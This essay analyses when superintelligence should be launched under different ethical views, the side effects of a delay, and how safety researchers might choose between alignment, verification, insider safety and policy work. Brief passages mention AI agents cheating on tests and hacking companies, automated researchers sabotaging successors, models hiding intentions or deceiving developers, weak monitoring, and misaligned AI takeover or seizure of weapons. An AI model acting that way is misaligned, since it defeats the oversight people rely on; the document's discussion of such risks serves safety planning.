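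At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%, so the chance of survival is 70%. If research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points a year, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 70% to 72%, a relative gain of 2.9%. That is larger than the share of people who die in a year, so waiting is better. If research lowers the risk by only 0.2 points a year, the relative gain is 0.3%, and launching is better. The break-even point is a little under 0.6 points a year.

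With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the answer is the same in both cases, although the first becomes close. His rate is too high for the next few years but more realistic for a long delay, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

On the impersonal view, deaths from old age hardly affect the timing, because humanity's future goes on without the people who die. The main reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, which is only a guess, and launching now carries a 30% risk, then a fall of 0.07 percentage points a year in that risk is enough to justify waiting. A fall of 0.2 points a year favours waiting on this view but launching on the other. If nothing else threatened civilisation, it would be right to wait for as long as the risk kept falling.

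If the risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the rule gives these results:

| What waiting costs | Yearly loss | Launch when the risk reaches | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% | 4 years |
| Deaths at today's rate | 0.8% | 7% | 14 years |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.1% | 1% | 33 years |

A person-affecting view can therefore support a substantial delay. In the earlier model, a ten-year delay raises the chance of solving the ten-year alignment problem from 11% to 60%. At Bostrom's death rate, 22% of people would die during those ten years, but the average person's chance of living to see an aligned superintelligence would still rise from 11% to about 47%.

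#### When hard alignment favours hurry

On the person-affecting view, someone could agree that alignment is very hard and still conclude that people now alive should accept the risk of launching instead of putting prevention first. If alignment is hard because research makes slow progress, each year of waiting reduces the risk only slightly, so there is less reason to wait. In Bostrom's basic model with a 50% starting risk, people should wait 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year, but launch at once if it removes 1%.

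The case for hurrying holds only under certain conditions, and is strongest when the risk is large but not overwhelming and people place a high value on a very long or much better life. If people discount the future by 3% a year and do not expect life to improve, slow progress is a reason to wait 29 years when the risk is 50%, and 76 years when it is 80%. If the risk is above 97%, launching now is worse than never launching, even without discounting.

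On the impersonal view, slow progress on safety is instead a reason to delay longer, because it takes more time to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two researchers who agree on every fact about alignment could therefore support opposite policies if they disagree about how much future generations matter.

### Whose preferences, and whose consent?

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom can disown the conclusions by pointing out that he explored only one ethical view, while policymakers may still take them as advice. Häggström thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first, when the one that includes future generations might come too late.

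In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He described it as one possible member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each influence a decision, and thought it worth finding out what each theory implies. But when a critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support going faster, he admitted this was plausible.

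One commenter objected that people also care about their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people who care about their children may prefer a later launch, but people who care about their elderly parents may prefer an earlier one. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that the wish for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk. Leaving it out is a large omission, since it may be the main reason people object to the gamble.

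Häggström guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people who are seriously ill might answer differently. But Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion comes from health economics, and nobody knows whether it describes people's attitudes to risking everyone's lives at once.

Another critic noticed that Bostrom's models treat a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Few would support killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Yet the gamble is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because 3% of humanity could rebuild after the killing, while no one could after extinction. Bostrom replied that his simple rule shows only when life expectancy rises, and that a risk that meets the rule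 is not necessarily acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

A further objection is that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in staking everything on a tiny chance of immortality. It would not have done so for a promised 1,400 years, since a 1% chance of that is worth only 14 years. But the required chance falls as the promised lifespan grows, and for 14,000 years a 0.3% chance would be enough. Discounting and risk aversion limit this effect, which is a good reason to trust the later models more than the simple rule.

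#### Consent

Even if an early launch would benefit most people on average, they might be entitled to refuse. Häggström thinks developers should get the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks might go too far. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A forum critic likewise complained that the patient in the surgery comparison has no say.

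Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. He wanted to work out what different choices would mean for people, regardless of who should make them. That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but the comparison with surgery is still flawed, because each patient can refuse an operation and nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

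A delay also raises the problem of consent, because people who are dying cannot opt out of a ban on something that might have cured them. Consent is therefore a reason to decide the timing publicly, but it does not settle what the decision should be.

#### A small concern for the future

Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. One reader proposed testing Bostrom's basic model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the model implies that people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. People willing to give up a tenth of their expected years could wait about 22 years, when the risk is 16%.

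Launching somewhat later than the best time on the person-affecting view halves the danger and lowers life expectancy only slightly. Someone would therefore have to be almost indifferent to future generations to follow the person-affecting timetable exactly.

### Side effects of a delay

A badly handled delay could also do harm regardless of how much future people matter. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He presents them as plausible but gives no evidence of how likely they are. Their importance depends on the kind of delay.

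**Less careful developers could gain ground.** This is mainly a risk of delays that only some developers observe. A company that pauses for less time than its lead stays in front, and Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A longer pause gives the advantage to whoever carries on. National rules could also push work abroad or, if they exempted national security, into military programmes with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. A treaty with good inspections would greatly reduce these problems, though a member could still cheat in secret.

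The harm from losing the lead to a careless rival also depends on how hard alignment is. If careful developers can align superintelligence and careless ones cannot, it matters a great deal who builds it first. If nobody can, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, losing the lead makes little difference to the danger. But in that case a pause by one company also achieves little, because the rival would build the dangerous system instead.

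**Progress could jump when limits on training lapse** if chips accumulate and algorithms improve during the delay. If the supply of chips doubled every year during a three-year halt, developers could then start a training run eight times larger than before. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the effective increase would be 216-fold. Chip supply and algorithmic efficiency would probably grow more slowly during a halt, since developers would have less reason to buy chips and less opportunity to test new methods. Even so, society could face a large advance without having had time to get used to intermediate systems.

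The danger is smaller if governments also restrict chips and research, or if they loosen the limits in steps. A shorter delay is also less dangerous because chips and ideas have less time to build up. In the most extreme case Bostrom describes, a halt would last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and no government could then control it.

**Governments could abuse the powers they use to enforce a delay.** The risk grows with the delay's length and strictness. A two-year suspension of the largest training runs would require inspectors in a limited number of data centres, while a ban lasting decades would probably also require monitoring small groups of chips and individual researchers. Officials could use the same powers against political opponents. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could move the world towards totalitarianism, especially if no country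 remained outside it.

Such a system could also make a temporary ban permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Even consistent decision-makers might postpone the launch forever if each new generation of officials was young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety. Clear conditions for ending the ban would help prevent this. On the impersonal view, a permanent ban is the most serious risk of prevention, because it could lose most of what the future might have contained, while a delay of centuries may lose very little.

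**Another catastrophe could happen during a delay.** This is mainly a reason to avoid very long delays. An independent extinction risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 1% over ten years and 5% over fifty. That is small compared with a 30% risk from superintelligence itself, but too much to accept once the risk from superintelligence has fallen to a few per cent and further research does little to reduce it. Catastrophes short of extinction are more likely and would also kill people, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented some of them.

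Some of these dangers would come from AI that already exists during the delay. Bostrom worries that systems slightly weaker than AGI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, and he thinks they are more likely to raise the death rate at first than to lower it. A halt that began before such systems existed would avoid many of these dangers, but a later pause would leave them in place unless it also restricted how people used the systems. This weakens the case for going "swift to harbor", because the period when AI can help most with alignment may also be a dangerous time to pause.

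**A pause could come too early.** If a pause began long before AI systems could automate their own research and nothing much happened, people might be less willing to accept another when it mattered. A premature warning could also discredit the people who gave it. These risks count against a single fixed pause now, but less against preparing inspections and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a halt. Campaigners might have to win back public trust after a premature pause, but a late pause would be worse because a closed loop of AI self-improvement might already be running.

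## What can researchers do if they cannot affect international policy?

A researcher can believe that the world should put preventing recursive self-improvement first and still do more good by working on something else. The world's priorities depend on what everybody could achieve together, while one person's depend on how much difference they would make, given what others are already doing. For example, a town facing a flood should put its flood wall first, but a doctor who lives there should probably keep treating patients.

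The argument for prevention includes the claim that, at the margin, no other effort does more to avoid a catastrophe. This claim doesn't distinguish between collective and individual effort. It could be true of a large, well-organised campaign even if a programmer with no political contacts could do more through other work.

### A policy job or a research job?

Suppose a machine-learning researcher can either join an alignment team or take a policy job with a tiny chance of influencing an international agreement. The chance of solving alignment in time is 11% in the model used earlier, where three years are left and the problem probably needs ten years of research. If 1,000 people work on alignment and progress grows with the square root of their number, one more researcher would speed up the field by 0.05% and raise the chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000.

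The policy job helps only by making a delay more likely. A ten-year delay would raise the chance of success by 49 percentage points. If the researcher would raise the chance of that delay by 1 in 10,000, the policy job does about half as much good as the research job. At 1 in 1,000, it does about five times as much, and the two jobs are equally good at about 1 in 5,000. A tiny chance of a large effect can therefore be worth more than a more likely small one, but nobody can estimate such chances well enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

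These marginal effects should include only the difference between what happens if the researcher takes the job and what happens otherwise. If the alignment team would have hired someone 90% as good, the researcher adds only a tenth of the value of their work, unless the other candidate does something useful elsewhere. The same applies to the policy job.

The marginal effect also depends on neglectedness, meaning how few people already work on a problem. If there were 100 alignment researchers instead of 1,000, one more would raise the chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much. The older essay *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* said that people worried about extinction put little emphasis on information security or on standards and monitoring. Such assessments go out of date as people act on them, so a researcher has to find out who is working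 on a problem now.

Comparative advantage matters when several people divide the work. Imagine that a lawyer with the same concerns is considering the same two jobs. The table shows how much each person would raise the chance of success, in chances per 100,000:

| | Research job | Policy job |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researcher | 10 | 5 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 4 |

The researcher would be better than the lawyer at both jobs, but only slightly better at policy. Together they achieve 14 if the researcher does the research and the lawyer does the policy work, and 6 if they swap. The researcher should therefore leave the policy job to the lawyer.

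A community also has a reason to spread its efforts that an individual lacks. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's 2025 safety plan because it depends on at least eight conditions all holding. If each condition were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. A community that supports alignment research, verification and public education could still succeed if one of them fails. One person who tried to do all three would probably do none of them well.

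### How much political will is there?

Which work is best also depends on how much governments and companies are willing to do about the risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguished plans by how much political will they require. The right-hand column below gives the kind of work each situation seems to favour.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What a researcher could usefully do |
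|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, through a strong agreement | Build verification tools and do alignment research that takes years |
| B | The American government, without such an agreement | Improve security and find ways to extend the country's lead |
| C | The leading company, which is a few months ahead | Prepare safety work so that the company can use a short pause well |
| D | A few concerned employees of an indifferent company | Develop cheap safeguards that do not get in colleagues' way |

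Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since written a roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume that a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the danger, such as slowing down for several months. Even then, they write, "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". This is their judgement, in notes they call a very rough draft. They expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than the plan recommends.

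If Plan C is that dangerous, helping the world move to Plan A or B may be worth more than carrying out Plan C slightly better. Greenblatt and Larsen treat "buying time" as a priority throughout. They suggest using AI systems to develop verification technology and to demonstrate risks to governments. They also mention developing weapons that would extend a country's lead, but acknowledge that this would be dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI could take control of the weapons. The first two suggestions would let technical researchers affect what governments can do without having to advise them.

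Opinions about which plan is likely can change quickly. Kokotajlo, who published his odds for the plans alongside *AI 2040*, became more optimistic in late July 2026, largely because of an open letter by AI company employees. He called the odds guesses. A researcher who doesn't know which plan to expect has reason to choose work that is useful under several. For example, a better test for hidden misbehaviour could help treaty inspectors, a cautious company or a few worried employees.

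### Technical work

**Alignment research** can make a closed self-improvement loop less dangerous or produce evidence that developers are not ready to start one, but it does not stop the loop. The best evidence that more of it would help comes from the experiments in which AI agents reduced known alignment failures. Agents can already search cheaply for ways to reduce known failures, so a person probably adds more by looking for failures nobody has measured yet or by checking the agents' conclusions.

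On its alignment blog in 2025, Anthropic described an approach that could be useful whether or not alignment can be solved. Developers would audit a model with many methods in parallel. Whenever they saw signs of misalignment, they would undo part of the training and try again. If they kept failing in the same ways, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment did not seem tractable.

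Alignment research is a good choice when alignment is moderately hard and developers will use the results. Under Plan D, developers will use only results that take little effort or money to adopt.

**Measuring research automation** affects recursive self-improvement indirectly, because governments need measurements to enforce a limit and companies need them to stop at a threshold. Outsiders can have some influence on how companies measure it. Anthropic, for example, reports its own progress on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argues that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace of AI unless they know more about how companies train their models and use them internally.

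There is no evidence yet that better measurement has slowed anyone down, and it could lead a company to speed up if it learned that it was falling behind. Measurement helps most before recursive self-improvement begins and while someone with authority is prepared to act on the results.

**Verification tools** would let governments check compliance with an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres is one to two years away, and mentions grants its author recommended to groups developing it. If governments agreed on a limit tomorrow, they might have to wait up to two years to enforce it. Building the tools now could save much of that time. If the self-improvement loop is only three years from closing, that could determine whether an agreement takes effect in time.

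Greenblatt and Larsen think AI could also help verify compliance with an agreement. An AI inspector might examine a rival's confidential data and report only whether the rival had complied. But nobody has tested such tools against a government determined to cheat, and they would be of little use if no government wanted an agreement. A researcher who chooses this work is betting that governments will become willing to make one before recursive self-improvement begins.

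#### Safety work inside a company

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes what a few employees could do in a company that doesn't take misalignment seriously. They could collect evidence of risk, add safeguards and do alignment research. Shlegeris imagines that they have about 3% of the company's computing power and very little political capital. Their safeguards would have to use few resources and be easy to follow, because the company would remove anything that made other people's work harder.

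Critics in the essay's discussion thought this was too hopeful. One argued that almost every useful safeguard changes other people's work. He thought 0.3% of the computing power was a better guess, though even that would allow useful research. Others expected such a company to keep information from the safety staff or to stop hiring people who worried about misalignment. The first critic did think the safety staff could monitor how the company used its own AI systems if they checked the records afterwards instead of interrupting the work.

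That kind of monitoring matters directly for recursive self-improvement, because it is how people would find out that automated researchers were cheating or sabotaging a successor. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in their pilot review, so this work can uncover faults a company has missed. The review does not show that ten employees could make an unwilling company fix them.

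People outside the company could help by developing safeguards that any company can adopt with few resources. Shlegeris suggests that if the least responsible company is ahead, its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize research the leader could use over reducing the risks from their own systems. This advice is uncomfortable for those rivals, but it makes sense if the leader's system is the dangerous one.

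### The employees' letter

Employees can also try to change policy together. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

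The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 people had signed by the next day. He also quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Senior people seem to have signed at a higher rate.

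Signing the statement was easier than signing an ordinary protest would have been. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Still, 267 of the original signatories stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Some presumably thought signing was risky.

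Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because he thought it assumed that AI is good and needs only a little extra care. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once recursive self-improvement had begun. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the danger but defended the wording, because stronger language would have attracted fewer signatures. People who disagree about whether to slow AI development can still agree that someone should develop the means to do it.

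The letter's effect is hard to determine. In the following months, Amodei called for pacing, OpenAI paused some of its training, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* shows that both companies were asking for ways to slow AI development in June, before the letter. Altman had also already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems less than two weeks before the letter, and that attack is a better explanation for OpenAI's pauses than the letter is. Nothing the American government has agreed to since the letter commits it to building the tools the employees asked for.

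The letter did make it harder to claim that only outsiders worry about automated research. Employees also learned from it how many of their colleagues agreed with them, which could help them take stronger action later. Staff who signed earlier letters had faced greater obstacles. In 2024, current and former employees complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports.

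### Refusing and leaving

An employee who refuses to help automate AI research has very little direct effect if the company can easily find a replacement. The effect is larger if the employee has rare skills or persuades others to refuse as well. As AI takes over more of the work, refusal will matter less for most employees but more for the few whose tasks AI still cannot do, because the rest of the research will be held up until those tasks are done.

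Scientists can abandon dangerous research together without a treaty, and have sometimes done so. Some biologists had been working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Many of them later warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune defences and spread unchecked, and publicly gave up the work. Restraint may be harder for AI companies because they have investors, customers and rivals, whereas curiosity drove most of the research on mirror life.

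Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He explained in a widely shared post, which Conitzer quotes, that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Martin reports that Coxon warned AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within days.

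Coxon's resignation probably drew attention to concerns that were already spreading, though nobody can say how much later the same debate would have begun without him. Amodei had signed the employees' letter more than six weeks earlier, so the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon prompted the essay or the rival companies' support for it. Martin attributes the wider change in opinion to the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic report about users seeking help with biological weapons, and a gradual build-up of warnings and personal experience with AI.

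Hubinger's example also shows that an employee can sometimes give the same warning without leaving. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one participant said he usually advised people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depended on their skills. He thought this reason for staying did not apply to Anthropic, where many others would continue the work. Another participant counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left, so departures can inform the public even when they don't change the company.

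Leaving is therefore most worthwhile for someone whose work speeds up recursive self-improvement, who has little influence inside the company, or who knows something the public should hear but cannot say it as an employee. Someone who runs one of the company's few effective safeguards has a much stronger reason to stay.

### Informing the public and giving money

Public opinion could make a delay more likely by changing what politicians think they can support, but there is little evidence that campaigns have done this. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. No moratorium followed. A commenter on *Open letter to doomers* mentions that the campaign group ControlAI has spoken with more than 100 British politicians, but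 that figure doesn't show whether the conversations had any effect.

Incidents seem to persuade lawmakers more than petitions do. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies, and calls this behaviour a warning shot. Researchers who investigate such incidents and explain them clearly may therefore do more to inform the public than those who write general warnings. Public education is most useful when opinion is unsettled, the speaker has knowledge that others lack, and some people with power are still undecided.

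Researchers could donate to work they cannot do themselves, such as verification research, independent measurement or alignment experiments. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the employees' letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, but it is unclear how much difference their support made.

In the earlier example, one additional researcher speeds up alignment research by 0.05%. If progress grows with the square root of spending, a donor would have to increase the field's budget by 0.1% to match that. This would take $100,000 a year if the world spent $100 million a year on alignment, the made-up figure from the 2021 essay on futility, and $1 million if it spent ten times as much. Whether a donation helps more than another researcher depends on whether the field is shorter of money or of capable people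 to hire. If the donor earns the money by automating AI research, the harm done by that job also counts against the donation.

### Does safety research speed up the danger?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives technical researchers a reason to doubt the most popular choice, which is to work on alignment. He argues that much of this work makes superintelligence easier to sell and so brings it closer. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for such work, which Nielsen calls "market-supplied safety". Other kinds of safety work, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, get much less money because nobody profits from them.

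Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed as a product, and that success helped set off a race between companies. Nielsen admits that alignment can reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but he thinks the greater danger is the destructive power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it. People could also remove a model's safeguards or build a model without any.

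Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere in society. He thinks that in most cases one additional person should work on governance, a pause or slowdown, or new institutions. He compares alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer may need stronger arms to reach the Olympics, but one who trains only with weights will get worse at swimming. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

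OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of this argument. Misbehaviour delayed a product, so anyone who had fixed the fault sooner would have helped OpenAI release a more capable model sooner. But users would also have received a safer model, and a company that repeatedly had to cancel launches might eventually have lowered its standards.

Alignment research can also bring the closed loop forward, and how much this matters depends on the project. In the model with three years left, making alignment research 30% faster is worthwhile if it brings the loop forward by less than about eight months. For one researcher who speeds up the field by 0.05%, the limit is about 13 hours. Inventing another technique like RLHF could easily bring the loop forward by more than that. Testing whether models hide their intentions, or showing that a popular safety method fails, probably would not.

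The objection also depends on companies waiting for better alignment. If they would release dangerous systems anyway, withholding alignment research would barely slow them and would leave the systems more dangerous. The objection is strongest when customers or regulators reject badly behaved AI. It is weakest when a company builds successor systems in private and cares only whether they are good at research, which is what people fear about recursive self-improvement.

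Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, replied that if a single superintelligence is going to end up controlling the world, alignment is the goal. Nielsen answered that he had not denied alignment's importance, but that it was a subsidiary goal and would probably always attract enough people without more encouragement. He also conceded that alignment work had probably made domination by a single system less likely, even as it accelerated progress towards one.

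Nielsen's claim that the market will supply enough alignment research is doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks every leading company invests far too little in it, even judged by the company's own interests. Companies also have more reason to fix a model that insults people, which loses sales at once, than one that might deceive its developers in three years. Nielsen's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid research that mainly improves products, but a weaker reason to avoid alignment research altogether.

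Nielsen's alternatives have a similar problem. He acknowledges that people working on governance and defence will increasingly need AI, which also strengthens the companies that sell it. He says he doesn't know how to avoid this.

### Do researchers underrate their influence?

Researchers may be able to influence international policy without persuading a president, because officials also need people who can define a dangerous capability, design a test or explain an incident. The American government was already restricting frontier models before the employees' letter. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. Politicians take responsibility for decisions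 like these, but they depend on technical judgements to make them.

Researchers can also try to influence state legislatures, which can require AI companies to test and report on their systems. Those who cannot get a meeting at the White House might be able to brief a state legislator's staff.

Good timing can also make up for a lack of status. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. An expert who drafts a rule for reporting incidents may have no influence for years until a crisis suddenly gives them a great deal.

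But researchers may have no usable plan to offer when that week comes. At the FAR.AI event in October 2026, Conitzer's working group filled a spreadsheet with conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. They ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. One person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because the members were picturing different outcomes. If an official had asked this group for a rule, it could only have answered that the question needed more research.

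Some ways of influencing policy also take very little time away from research. Suppose the employees' letter raised the chance of a two-year delay by one percentage point, which is a guess and may be far too high. In the model without AI help, such a delay raises the chance of solving the ten-year problem by 13 points. Each of the 1,134 signatures would then have helped as much as about 60 hours of work by the additional researcher in the earlier example. If the true effect was a hundred times smaller, each signature would still have helped as much as about half an hour of that work, and signing took only a few minutes.

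The case for changing careers is weaker. The letter attracted attention largely because chief executives and chief scientists signed it, so an unknown researcher cannot expect the same response. People also hear more about the advisers whose proposals became law than about the many whose proposals nobody read. A researcher can test whether they can affect policy with little commitment, by answering a government consultation, sending a short proposal to the officials responsible for it or spending a few months on secondment. If officials come back with questions, the researcher has a better chance of affecting policy than they thought.
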